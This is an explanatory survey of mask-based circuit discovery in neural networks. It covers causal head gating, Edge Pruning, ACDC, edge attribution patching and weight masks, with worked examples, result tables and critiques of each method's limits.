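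The example settings in *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, a Python package for the method on PyPI, are ten masks, 500 updates without the push, and 500 with it at a weight of 0.15.

### From two gate values to three roles

A facilitating head stays open even when training pushes it to close, and an interfering head stays closed even when training pushes it to open. An irrelevant head follows the push in both directions. Nam and colleagues turn this into three scores:

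facilitation = G⁻

interference = 1 − G⁺

irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

Three heads with typical gate values show how the scores work.

| G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Facilitating |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Interfering |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | Irrelevant |

The formula for irrelevance comes from the table of roles in the paper. A sentence in its text gives G⁻ × (1 − G⁺) instead, which must be a slip, since it would give the irrelevant head in the last row a score of 0.0004. The swapped product does measure something, though. Adding up the three scores gives

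facilitation + interference + irrelevance = 1 + G⁻ × (1 − G⁺)

so the scores add up to 1 unless a head is open under pressure to close and closed under pressure to open. Nam and colleagues say that their two fits do diverge on rare occasions, possibly because of complicated interactions between heads. The product is a quick way to find the heads where this happened.

The Python package and *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* both use "interfering" for a head with a high G⁺ and a low G⁻, which the original paper calls irrelevant. The package also reverses the paper's sign convention, describing the fit with a positive penalty as the one that closes gates. Users of the package should therefore check both gate values before reporting that a head harms the task.

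The label "irrelevant" is also too strong, because it covers heads that do useful work the model can manage without. When either unit 1 or unit 2 of the three-unit network is enough by itself, pressure to close the gates can leave only one of them open, while pressure to open them leaves both open. One unit then counts as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, although they do the same thing. Another run could swap their roles, which is one reason a head's role can vary between seeds.

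### Head roles in four Llama models

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1, 3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One of the two 3-billion-parameter models had extra training to follow instructions. The tasks were syntax questions from BIG-Bench, multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and mathematics problems from OpenMathInstruct2. A head counts towards a role when its score for that role is at least 0.5.

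| Task | Irrelevant heads | Facilitating heads |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% |

The remaining heads, roughly 8% to 11% for each task, either interfere or have no score that high. Nam and colleagues attribute the larger share of facilitating heads in mathematics to the task's difficulty, since it requires several steps of reasoning.

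That is plausible, but the length of the answers could produce the same pattern. A worked solution in mathematics has many more tokens than the answer to a multiple-choice question. The loss, as written, sums the log-probability over all of them, while the push on the gates doesn't grow with the length of the text. The same λ is therefore weaker relative to the log-probability term for mathematics, and will move fewer gates. A solution also contains ordinary English and mathematical notation, so the heads that produce these would count as facilitating too. Repeating the fits with λ scaled to the length of the target, or scoring only the final answer, would help separate the explanations.

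The shares were very similar across the four models. Nam and colleagues correlated the results for every pair of models on each task and score, and the 54 correlations averaged 0.992, with a minimum of 0.949. These correlations don't show that the same heads have the same roles in each model. The models have different numbers of heads, which can't be matched one to one, so the correlations presumably compare the distributions of the scores. Two curves that both rise from 0% to 100% of heads will nearly always correlate strongly. The safer conclusion is that the mix of roles depends much more on the task than on the size of the model.

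### Closing heads to check the scores

A role is a prediction about what happens when the head's gate closes. To test these predictions, Nam and colleagues sorted the heads by each score and worked down from the top. At each step they ran the model twice with the G⁺ gates, once with the selected heads' gates fully open and once with them closed, and compared the log-probability of the target text.

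The results matched the predictions for all three roles. Closing more and more facilitating heads made the target text less likely, and closing irrelevant heads changed almost nothing. Closing interfering heads made the target text more likely until none were left. Han et al. (2025), in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, also found that closing heads can improve a frozen language model's performance on a task.

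G⁺ was a sensible choice for this test because it closes only the interfering heads and is therefore much closer to the intact network than G⁻, which may close most heads. The published test closes up to 50 heads per score. In the smallest model, the irrelevant heads would number about 320 (63% of 512), so closing 50 of them is a mild test of whether the whole group is dispensable.

The test also doesn't show whether a facilitating head is specific to the task. Huang examined this for the copying task in GPT-2 small by selecting the five heads whose closing did the most damage on half of the prompts, then testing them on the other half. Closing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads, and none of 1,000 random sets of five heads did as much damage. But the selected heads also mattered for arithmetic.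 Their extra effect on copying was only slightly larger than random heads would show (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). Causal head gating scores are open to the same doubt, since a head that the model needs for all text would count as facilitating for every task.

### Comparison with causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis starts from a hypothesis about what a head does. The researcher writes a pair of prompts that differ only in the relevant respect, copies the head's output from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. This method gives more specific results than head gating, but it needs carefully matched prompts, which are hard to write for mathematics problems because the problems have little in common.

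Nam and colleagues compared the methods on the instruction-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In one set of tasks, the model had to infer a rule from ten examples, such as giving a word's opposite or its French translation. To find the heads that carry the rule, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the rule disappeared, and then restored one head's original output at a time. They selected heads whose effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. The second set of tasks used abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. For these, they used an earlier study's procedure to find heads that handle the abstract symbols.

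They then fitted 10 masks per rule task and 20 per pattern task, and gave each head its highest facilitation score across all runs. The heads selected by mediation analysis scored significantly higher than the rest (p < 10⁻⁸ on the rule tasks and p < 10⁻¹⁵ on the pattern tasks).

Taking the highest score is reasonable if a model has several redundant circuits, because a head may belong to only one of them. It also raises the scores of all heads, including those that got a high value once by luck. The comparison with the other heads accounts for this, so the agreement with mediation analysis is real. Heads that mediation analysis picks out tend to have high facilitation scores, but a high score doesn't imply that mediation analysis would pick out the head. Nam and colleagues describe mediation analysis as precise but likely to miss heads, and their own method as less precise but less likely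 to miss them. Head gating is therefore useful for finding candidate heads but poor at determining what each one does.

### Separating examples from instructions

A task usually combines several skills, and one mask can't separate them. To give the opposite of a word after seeing ten examples, the model has to infer the rule and also know the opposite. Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version of their method, which trains one mask on two forms of the same task:

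loss = loss on the form to keep − loss on the form to suppress

The mask does well when the model can still handle one form and fails on the other. Gates on heads that both forms need should stay open, and gates on heads that only the suppressed form needs should close. The paper's formula includes a term that pushes gates closed in each of the two losses, with the same λ. These terms cancel exactly, so anyone reimplementing the method should add the term once, separately.

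They used the six rule tasks in two forms, one with ten examples and the other with a written description of the task and a single example. They trained each mask on five of the tasks and tested it on the sixth. When the mask suppressed examples, accuracy on the sixth task fell to zero in the ten-example form. When it suppressed instructions, accuracy collapsed on the prompts with instructions. The masks were not trained on the sixth task, so they must have affected something that tasks in the same form have in common.

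How well the other form survived depended on the task. The table shows the accuracy for turning singular nouns into plurals.

| Gates | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All open | 98% | 98% |
| Trained to keep examples and suppress instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Trained to keep instructions and suppress examples | 0% | 21% |

Suppressing instructions barely affected the model's use of examples, but suppressing examples also removed most of its ability to follow instructions. Performance held up on four of the six tasks when the mask kept examples, and on three when it kept instructions. It held up under both masks only for translating into French and forming the past tense, and under neither for giving opposites.

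Nam and colleagues conclude that following instructions and learning from examples may use separable heads, depending on the task. The results for French and the past tense support this. In the plural task, the two skills seem to share heads, perhaps partly because the instruction prompts contained a single example. Edge Pruning, which gates connections, produced circuits with much more overlap for a similar pair of prompts.

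The zeros in the table may not mean that the mask removed the skill. The loss on the suppressed form has no upper limit, so the training objective keeps improving as the right answer becomes less likely, even after the model can no longer compute it. A mask could achieve this by keeping heads that favour wrong answers. A safer design would stop rewarding the mask once accuracy on the suppressed form had fallen to chance.

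### What the method leaves out

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds heads that matter without explaining why they matter or what they compute, and that the contrastive version helps only a little. They recommend combining the method with others that test a specific hypothesis, and running several fits because a head's role can change from one fit to the next.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao, 2026) goes beyond listing important heads and explains how three models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example into the position of the label that follows it, which lets the model look up the right label for a new input. Other heads suppress the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour. The evidence comes from copying activations between closely matched prompts, comparing the effect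 of closing these heads with that of closing random heads, and steering the model with its own signals. The mechanism was the same in all three models, but different heads carried it out, so a list of important heads from one model would have been little help with the next.

The method also puts no gates on the feed-forward layers, the layers of ordinary neurons that follow each attention layer, so they stay open in every mask. When a few heads are "sufficient" for a task, they are sufficient only together with all the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of the model's weights. If the knowledge that the capital of France is Paris sits in those layers, no setting of the head gates will locate it. A closed head outputs zero, which can also cause the damage that Li and Janson call spoofing in the feed-forward layers after it. The three roles might therefore change if closed heads output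 a mean or a trained constant instead.

### Later uses of head gates

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* applies causal head gating to a model's errors. It sorts multiple-choice answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5. It then fits gates separately for each group, with the model's own answers as the targets, so a "facilitating" head for confident errors is one that helps to produce them. The final mask combines heads that facilitate confident errors with heads that don't facilitate confident right answers, and typically closes six to eight heads.

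On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 0.049 with the mask and 0.057 with a much simpler method, rescaling the model's confidence with a single number. Accuracy was 61.2% with the mask and 60.1% with rescaling, but the mask's accuracy varied by about 6 points between runs. The gain is small, and it is hard to interpret because the masking method ranks candidate heads by the larger of their two gate values. A head that Nam and colleagues would call interfering has two low values and comes last, but a dispensable head has one high value and ranks about as high as a facilitating one. Some of the six to eight chosen heads may therefore do very little.

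The random-head control is inconclusive. Closing a random set of heads of matching size cut accuracy to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Closing six to eight random heads out of 1,024 seems very unlikely to do this much damage. The result is close to the 21.9% from closing every candidate head, which suggests that the random sets matched that much larger mask in size. A fair control for the final mask would close six to eight random heads, preferably from the same layers.

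*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* compares trained masks with random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. Each mask selects a fixed number of heads and is trained on the whole combination at once. The researchers replaced the selected heads' outputs with those from another run of the model instead of with zero, copying from runs with altered activations into unaltered runs and vice versa. On validation data, the trained masks changed the model's reports more than the random sets did. The effect in both directions also appeared on new test prompts in all three models.

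## A worked case with the connections between components

Gates on attention heads can identify which heads a task needs, but not where those heads send their signals. Gates on the connections between components can identify where the signals go, but only after a change in how the network adds them up.

### What a connection gate adds

Suppose head A writes a signal of 1 into the residual stream, and heads B and C both read it. Head B adds three times the signal to the score of the right answer, and head C subtracts three times the signal from that score. The rest of the network adds 1 to the score, and a closed gate passes on zero.

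| Gate closed | Score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 |
| Head A | 1 |
| Connection from A to B | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Connection from A to C | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Closing head A changes nothing, so a mask over heads would probably mark it as irrelevant. The connection gates show that A sends its output to one head that helps with the task and another that interferes, and that these effects cancel out.

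Since a head's query, key and value inputs have separate connections, an open connection also suggests how the head uses the signal. The signal may affect where the head attends (query or key) or what it passes on (value).

An ordinary transformer has no place to put such a gate. It adds every output to the residual stream, and all later components read the same total, so removing A's signal from the total removes it for B and C alike. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore rewrote the model to keep a list of all earlier outputs and add them up separately for each component that reads them. They call this a disentangled residual stream. The input to component i is

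input to i = sum over earlier components j of [g_ji × y_j + (1 − g_ji) × ỹ_j]

where y_j is component j's output on the prompt, ỹ_j is its output on a corrupted prompt, and g_ji is the gate on the connection from j to i.

Suppose three earlier components output 2, 3 and 4 on the prompt and 1, 5 and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In the ordinary model, every later component receives the sum of the prompt outputs, 9. In the rewritten model, a component with gates of 1, 0 and 1 receives 2 + 5 + 4 = 11, and one with gates of 0, 1 and 1 receives 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. With every gate set to 1, every later component receives 9, so the rewriting doesn't change what the model computes, though it takes more memory during training.

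### Testing connections one at a time

Two automatic methods for finding circuits of connections came before Edge Pruning. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a greedy search. It closes one connection by replacing its signal with the value from a corrupted prompt, then measures how much the output changes. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, the connection stays closed. Otherwise, ACDC reopens it. The search then moves on to the next connection, and the connections still open at the end form the circuit.

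A threshold on each step doesn't limit the total increase in KL divergence. With a threshold of 0.01, closing 500 connections that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would raise it by 4.5. ACDC also never revisits a decision, so each one reflects the connections already closed but not those closed later.

The search is also slow. Bhaskar and colleagues needed more than five hours to run ACDC on GPT-2 small with 200 prompts, and more than eleven with 400. CodeLlama-13B is over 100 times larger and has over 100 times as many connections to test.

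### Scoring all connections at once

Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues also introduced in 2023, gives every connection a derivative score:

score = |(sender's corrupted output − sender's original output) · ∂L/∂(receiver's input)|

The method keeps the connections with the highest scores. It needs only one run on the original prompts, one on the corrupted prompts and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

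The method has the weaknesses of any derivative score. It measures each connection with all the others open, which is a particular problem here because the final circuit will have more than 90% of them closed.

### Edge Pruning step by step

Edge Pruning trains all the gates together, so the loss always reflects the combination of connections currently open.

1. For each prompt, write a corrupted version with a small change that alters the right answer. On the GPT-2 tasks, Bhaskar and colleagues kept the template and swapped in the details of another random example.
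2. Freeze the weights, and run the original model on both versions. Save every component's output on the corrupted prompt and the model's predictions on the original one.
3. Attach a hard concrete gate to every connection and another to every component. The effective gate on a connection is its own gate multiplied by the gate of the component that sends the signal.
4. Run the gated network on the original prompt, using the formula above to mix original and corrupted signals.
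5. Compute the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, add the sparsity penalty, and adjust the gates.
6. Repeat while raising the target sparsity from zero.
7. Round the gates and measure the circuit on test prompts.

Bhaskar and colleagues added component gates because training otherwise got stuck at low sparsity. A single component gate can close all 409 outgoing connections of a head in GPT-2 small's first layer, which would otherwise have to be closed individually.

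### Results on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching on four tasks: IOI with a single sentence template, IOI with 30 templates, comparing years, and choosing a pronoun, such as "he" after "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't".

On the single-template and pronoun tasks, all three methods were about equally faithful when many connections stayed open, and Edge Pruning was slightly better when few did. On the other two tasks, Edge Pruning was much more faithful. For IOI with 30 templates, it found a circuit with 98.8% of the connections closed that matched the faithfulness and performance of an ACDC circuit with 96.8% closed. The Edge Pruning circuit kept roughly 390 connections open and the ACDC circuit 1,040, a 2.65-fold difference by the paper's count. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing or scoring connections individually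 works well when a task has only one template or very few possible answers.

They also varied the number of training prompts for the task with 30 templates, keeping 96.6% of the connections closed.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
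| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing randomly between the two names in the sentence would give a KL divergence of about 0.69, so at this size the circuits from both older methods were worse than guessing. More prompts didn't help edge attribution patching, which suggests that its errors came from the approximation rather than a lack of data.

Edge Pruning's time barely grew because the number of training steps was fixed. With 3,000 steps of 32 prompts, it processes at most 96,000 prompts, however large the dataset. With 100,000 prompts, both methods processed nearly every prompt once, so the comparison at that size is fair. With a few hundred prompts, edge attribution patching is still far faster.

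Edge attribution patching looks much worse in these numbers than in *MIB*, where a derivative score matched mask training on IOI in GPT-2. The measures differ, since *MIB* averages the logit difference over many circuit sizes, while the KL divergence here covers the whole vocabulary at one small size. A circuit may favour the right name over the wrong one and still give a lot of probability to unrelated words.

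Bhaskar and colleagues also closed the connections in the rounded circuits one by one. The effect of closing a connection in the circuit was almost proportional to the effect of closing it in the full model, which is good evidence that the circuits use connections that the intact model relies on for the same task. Closing some connections had no effect on the full model but a small effect on the circuit, perhaps because the circuit had lost its backup routes. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

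For the two Tracr circuits that Edge Pruning recovered exactly, Bhaskar and colleagues used zero as the replacement value and chose the target sparsity, learning rates and other settings separately for each network. An ordinary model has no known circuit to guide such choices.

A circuit small enough to read may no longer perform the task well. Bhaskar and colleagues drew only two of their GPT-2 circuits, because the others had too many connections to draw legibly. The pronoun circuit they drew had about 70 connections and an accuracy of 55%, on a task where the answer is nearly always "he" or "she".

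### A 13-billion-parameter model

To test the method on a larger model, Bhaskar and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", each containing three to six "True" or "False" values. They trained one mask on prompts with an instruction and no examples, and another on prompts with three solved examples and no instruction.

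| Open connections | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

With less than 0.04% of the connections open, each circuit's accuracy on its own prompts was within 3 percentage points of the full model's. But the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of its prompts, and the example circuit on only 91.25%. Some of the circuits' right answers must therefore be ones the full model got wrong, which accuracy alone does not show.

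The circuits are small partly because of the replacement values. If the corrupted prompt differs from the original only in the expression, the circuit doesn't need the connections that detect the instruction or the pattern in the examples.

Even a circuit with 1,041 connections is hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small part of the example circuit, in which a head in layer 8 feeds the value input of a head in layer 10. At an "and" or "or", the layer 8 head attends to the token just before the operator. The layer 10 head attends from the value after the operator back to the operator, and reads what the layer 8 head wrote there. Together they seem to compute the result of the operation. The attention pattern is the same when the first operand is a whole bracketed expression. Bhaskar and colleagues speculate that the model might guess the bracket's value and check it later,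 but they haven't tested this. Without connection gates, they might not have noticed that these heads work together.

Each CodeLlama run took around 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. A typical GPT-2 run took 45 minutes on one processor.

### Do instructions and examples share a circuit?

The two CodeLlama circuits share 653 connections, 62.7% of those in the smaller circuit. Each circuit also works fairly well on the other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains a large part of the model's performance in both formats. Nam and colleagues used the contrastive version of head gating and concluded nearly the opposite, that instruction following and learning from examples rely on separable circuits.

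The studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Edge Pruning | Contrastive head gating |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CodeLlama-13B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned |
| Task | Evaluating true/false expressions | Six word tasks, such as forming plurals |
| Prompts with examples | Three examples | Ten examples |
| Prompts with instructions | No examples | One example |
| Unit | Connections | Attention heads |
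| Closed gate passes on | Activations from a corrupted prompt | Zero |
| Training objective | Match the full model on one format | Perform one format and fail the other |
| Test | New prompts from the same task | A task left out of training |

The most important difference is the objective. Edge Pruning searches for everything that one format needs, so comparing two of its masks shows how much the formats share. The contrastive method searches for any set of closures that breaks one format but not the other, and a single difference between the circuits can be enough for that.

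Suppose the format with examples needs units 1 to 10, and the format with instructions needs units 1 to 9 and unit 11. Closing unit 10 breaks the format with examples and doesn't affect the other. A contrastive mask would find this closure and get an almost perfect score, even though the formats share nine of their ten units. A mask that can suppress one format therefore shows that the circuits differ, but not that they are disjoint. To show that they are disjoint, a researcher would have to find the whole circuit for each format, close all of one circuit's units and check that the other format still works.

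The instruction and example circuits in CodeLlama overlap, but a contrastive mask could still pick out many connections that they don't share. The instruction circuit has 388 connections that the example circuit lacks, and the example circuit has 811 that the instruction circuit lacks. The unshared connections matter, because the shared ones alone score 68.25% on prompts with examples, while the full example circuit scores 87.25%.

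The choice of replacement values may also help explain why the studies' results differ. If the corrupted prompts kept the format, Edge Pruning would mostly find the connections that evaluate the expression, which the two formats are likely to share. Setting heads to zero removes everything they carry, including any signal that tells the model which task to do, and the formats are most likely to differ in that signal. Both results would then be right about different parts of the process, because the model would recognise the task differently in each format but carry it out in much the same way. This fits the plural task in the head-gating study, where suppressing examples also removed most of the model's ability to follow instructions.

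It is also unclear how large an overlap of 62.7% is. It is certainly not a coincidence, since two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one connection on average. A more useful comparison is with two masks trained on the same format, which would also differ somewhat. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 small with 12 different seeds for each of three tasks. The circuits for a task were consistently faithful, but two of them usually shared only 50–70% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. By the same measure, the two CodeLlama circuits share 35% of their connections (653 of 1,852). Some of the difference between them could therefore come from the seed rather than the format, and only repeated runs on CodeLlama could show how much.

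Edge Pruning can also find circuits that don't overlap. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer to predict several sequences of numbers that interrupt one another. Each segment starts with a label that identifies its sequence. When a sequence resumes, the model can predict the first value only by using the label, but it can predict the second value from the first. Edge Pruning found a circuit of 200 of the model's 32,936 connections for the first value and one of 40 for the second, with no connections in common.

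| Circuit | Squared error, first value | Squared error, second value |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| First-value circuit | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Second-value circuit | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Daniels and colleagues also found evidence for two mechanisms without using a mask. When they replaced the label with that of another sequence, the prediction of the first value got much worse, while later predictions hardly changed. The circuit result is preliminary because they trained the masks on a single arrangement of sequences, had no separate test set, and set the values passed through closed connections to zero.

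On this evidence, instructions and examples seem to share much of the circuit for carrying out a task and differ in part of it, probably the part that identifies the task. A direct test would run both methods on the same model and prompts, with the same replacement values and several seeds.

### Scoring first, then training

Training a gate on every connection is wasteful if a quick score can rule out most of them. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, first score every connection in GPT-2 small with edge attribution patching and discard those with very low scores. They then run Edge Pruning on the rest, using the scores to set the gates' starting values.

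On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, with about 94% of the connections closed, the hybrid of edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The two circuits were about equally faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for Edge Pruning, and logit differences of 3.42 and 3.48. Edge attribution patching alone took 4 seconds, and its circuit had a logit difference of 3.13.

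The threshold for discarding connections has to be low. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads stop later heads from copying the wrong name. These heads work together and score low individually, so edge attribution patching loses some of them when it keeps only a few connections. The hybrid kept all four that Gu and colleagues looked for, because the scores removed only the least promising connections and training determined which of the rest to keep. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one small model and did not tune the threshold, so the time saved could be quite different on other tasks or models.

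### Learning how to search

Edge Pruning, ACDC and edge attribution patching start from scratch on every new task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead uses trial and error to train a network, called a policy, to choose which connections to close in GPT-2 small. At each step the policy can close 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, close all of one component's outgoing connections, or stop. Its reward rises as the circuit gets smaller and falls steeply if the circuit's faithfulness drops below a target.

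Khadka trained one policy on 12 tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven new ones. Earlier studies had named important components for six of these, and the policy's circuits contained most or all of them, such as 11 of 12 for matching a verb to its subject. The circuits were less faithful on some tasks than others. On a simple logic puzzle, the circuit had 1,175 connections and a faithfulness score of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. After brief extra training on the puzzle, the policy produced a circuit with 290 connections that scored 0.92.

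The policy learned something general about pruning. Policies trained from scratch on the same task typically produced circuits 1.65 times larger than this policy did after its extra training, even though they trained for more than twice as long.

The policy is not yet a better way to find a circuit. ACDC found a smaller circuit at a faithfulness of 0.9 or more on nine of ten tasks, and the policy's circuits on those tasks had 1.4 to 5.8 times as many connections. Applying the policy takes about 2,500 runs of the model per task, compared with 3,400 to 19,900 for ACDC, but the extra training adds about 40,000 runs per task, and the original training took around 600,000. Even without the extra training, the policy would have to be used on roughly 100 tasks to save as many runs as its original training took.

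The policy also searches only the 3,000 connections that integrated gradients select beforehand, which limits the faithfulness it can reach. Khadka didn't compare the policy with Edge Pruning. ACDC's good results here don't contradict its poor ones on IOI with 30 templates, because each task here used only 20 pairs of prompts and each version of IOI had its own sentence frame.

### When there are too many connections to gate

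Connection gates become impractical when the units are features from a sparse autoencoder. If two layers have 30,000 features each, there are 900 million possible connections between them, and each would need its own gate.

Yin and colleagues use regression instead of gates. Their method, CircuitLasso, selects a small set of earlier units that predicts each later one, without corrupted prompts or backward passes through the network. On 17 InterpBench models, it took an average of 16.3 seconds, compared with 49.1 for integrated gradients and 33.7 for edge attribution patching. Its circuits differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.16 connections, compared with 2.98 for integrated gradients and 3.61 for edge attribution patching. Most of its errors were missing connections.

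Regression is faster but doesn't provide causal evidence, because two units can rise and fall together without either one affecting the other. When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". They call the link spurious and suspect it arises because these words often occur in the same sentences. Closing a gate on the connection would test whether the network uses it, so researchers could use regression to find candidate connections and a trained mask to check them.

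### Gating connections and weights together

A connection gate shows that one head reads another's output, but not which of the reader's weights use it. DiscoGP, a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues, prunes connections and weights together, an approach known as sheaf discovery. The weights left open show which part of the receiving component handles the signal. However, even GPT-2 small has about 117 million weights, and gating them adds to the risk that training the gates assembles a function the original network doesn't use.

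## A worked case with individual weights

Two functions can pass through the same neuron without sharing any computation, because a neuron only adds up its inputs and each function may use a different set of incoming weights. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires for this reason, and put their gates on weights. A mask over weights can separate two functions that would appear to overlap in a mask over neurons.

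### One mask per subtask

They first train a network on a whole task until it makes almost no mistakes, then freeze it. They pick a subtask that the network can already do, usually a subset of its training examples, and train a mask on that subtask alone. They repeat this for the other subtask, starting from the same frozen network, and test each mask on both subtasks. Every weight has its own Gumbel-sigmoid gate, of the kind described earlier.

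The results depend heavily on the size of the penalty on open gates. If the penalty is too low, both masks keep weights that neither subtask needs, so the subtasks appear to share them. If it is too high, the masks remove weights that the subtasks do need. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by training a mask on the full task, where masking should reduce performance very little. They raise the penalty until performance starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network performs adequately, for example at more than 95% of its original level.

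### Addition and multiplication

The network that adds and multiplies receives two two-digit numbers and a signal for the operation, and it outputs the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, so the network can easily share weights between them. Csordás and colleagues tested a recurrent network (an LSTM) and a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 neurons.

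The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. The two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "inverted" marks the complement of a mask.

| Gates | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
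| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Addition mask, inverted | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Multiplication mask, inverted | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Under each mask, the networks performed that mask's operation perfectly but failed at the other. On multiplication problems under the addition mask, the feedforward network mostly added the numbers despite the signal, whereas the LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

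The inverted masks show that this separation is limited. With the addition weights removed, the feedforward network still multiplied correctly 69% of the time, but the LSTM almost never did. Removing the much larger set of multiplication weights ruined both operations in both networks. Each operation therefore has weights of its own but also depends on weights the other uses.

### Measuring overlap

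Csordás and colleagues use two measures of how much two masks overlap:

intersection over union (IoU) = weights open in both masks / weights open in at least one

intersection over minimum (IoMin) = weights open in both masks / weights open in the smaller mask

Suppose the addition mask keeps 100 weights, the multiplication mask keeps 380, and 60 weights are in both. Together the masks keep 100 + 380 − 60 = 420 distinct weights, so IoU is 60/420, or 0.14, and IoMin is 60/100, or 0.60. If all 100 addition weights were also in the multiplication mask, IoMin would be 1 but IoU would be only 100/380, or 0.26. IoU can therefore be low just because one mask is much larger than the other. For the two CodeLlama circuits in the previous section, the 62.7% was an IoMin and the 35% was an IoU.

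Both measures also depend on how many gates are open. Two random masks that each keep half of a network's weights have an expected IoU of about 0.33 and an expected IoMin of 0.5. If each keeps 2%, the expected values fall to about 0.01 and 0.02. Csordás and colleagues don't rely on overlap alone because nobody knows how much sharing to expect. They prefer to measure how much accuracy drops when a mask is applied.

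### Adding twice

The second experiment tests whether a network uses the same weights to do the same task twice. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and outputs a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits of each. Each sum has its own inputs and outputs. Both sums use the same operation and range of numbers, so a network could learn to add once and route both pairs through the same hidden weights.

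A feedforward network can't do this for both pairs at once because their signals would mix, so Csordás and colleagues ran it twice, each time with one pair set to zero. They tested the LSTM with both pairs present throughout and with one pair after the other.

| Network | Mask | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | a + b, inverted | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | c + d, inverted | 92% | 21% |
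| LSTM, both pairs at once | a + b, inverted | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | c + d, inverted | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | a + b, inverted | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | c + d, inverted | 99% | 3% |

Removing all the weights needed for one sum barely affected the other, so the network had learned addition twice. The result was much the same when the LSTM received the pairs one at a time, which removes any reason to compute the sums in parallel.

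To test whether the method can detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the pairs were indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

### Specialised modules without reuse

Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to use different weights for different functions but don't reuse the same weights for the same function. Whether two functions shared weights depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were similar. They tentatively suggest that reuse is hard to learn because it requires the network to move data from different places into one module without changing its form, while ordinary weights move and transform data in the same step.

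Spare capacity is another likely reason for the limited sharing. A network with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 neurons could already learn to add and multiply, and the one in the main experiment was far larger, so sharing weights had little benefit. An experiment on handwritten digits supports this. Each new task shuffled the pixels differently, so a new first layer could undo the shuffling and the later layers could stay the same. Csordás and colleagues trained weights and masks together and froze the weights each task used. The tasks shared less than 20% of the weights while the network had free space, and substantial sharing began only when it was full.

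The double-addition network was also more redundant than the table suggests. When Csordás and colleagues inverted a mask only in the hidden layers and kept all the weights in the input and output layers, the network solved both sums about 90% of the time, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They take this to mean that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each add. On that reading, the weights selected by the mask for a + b are one adding module among several.

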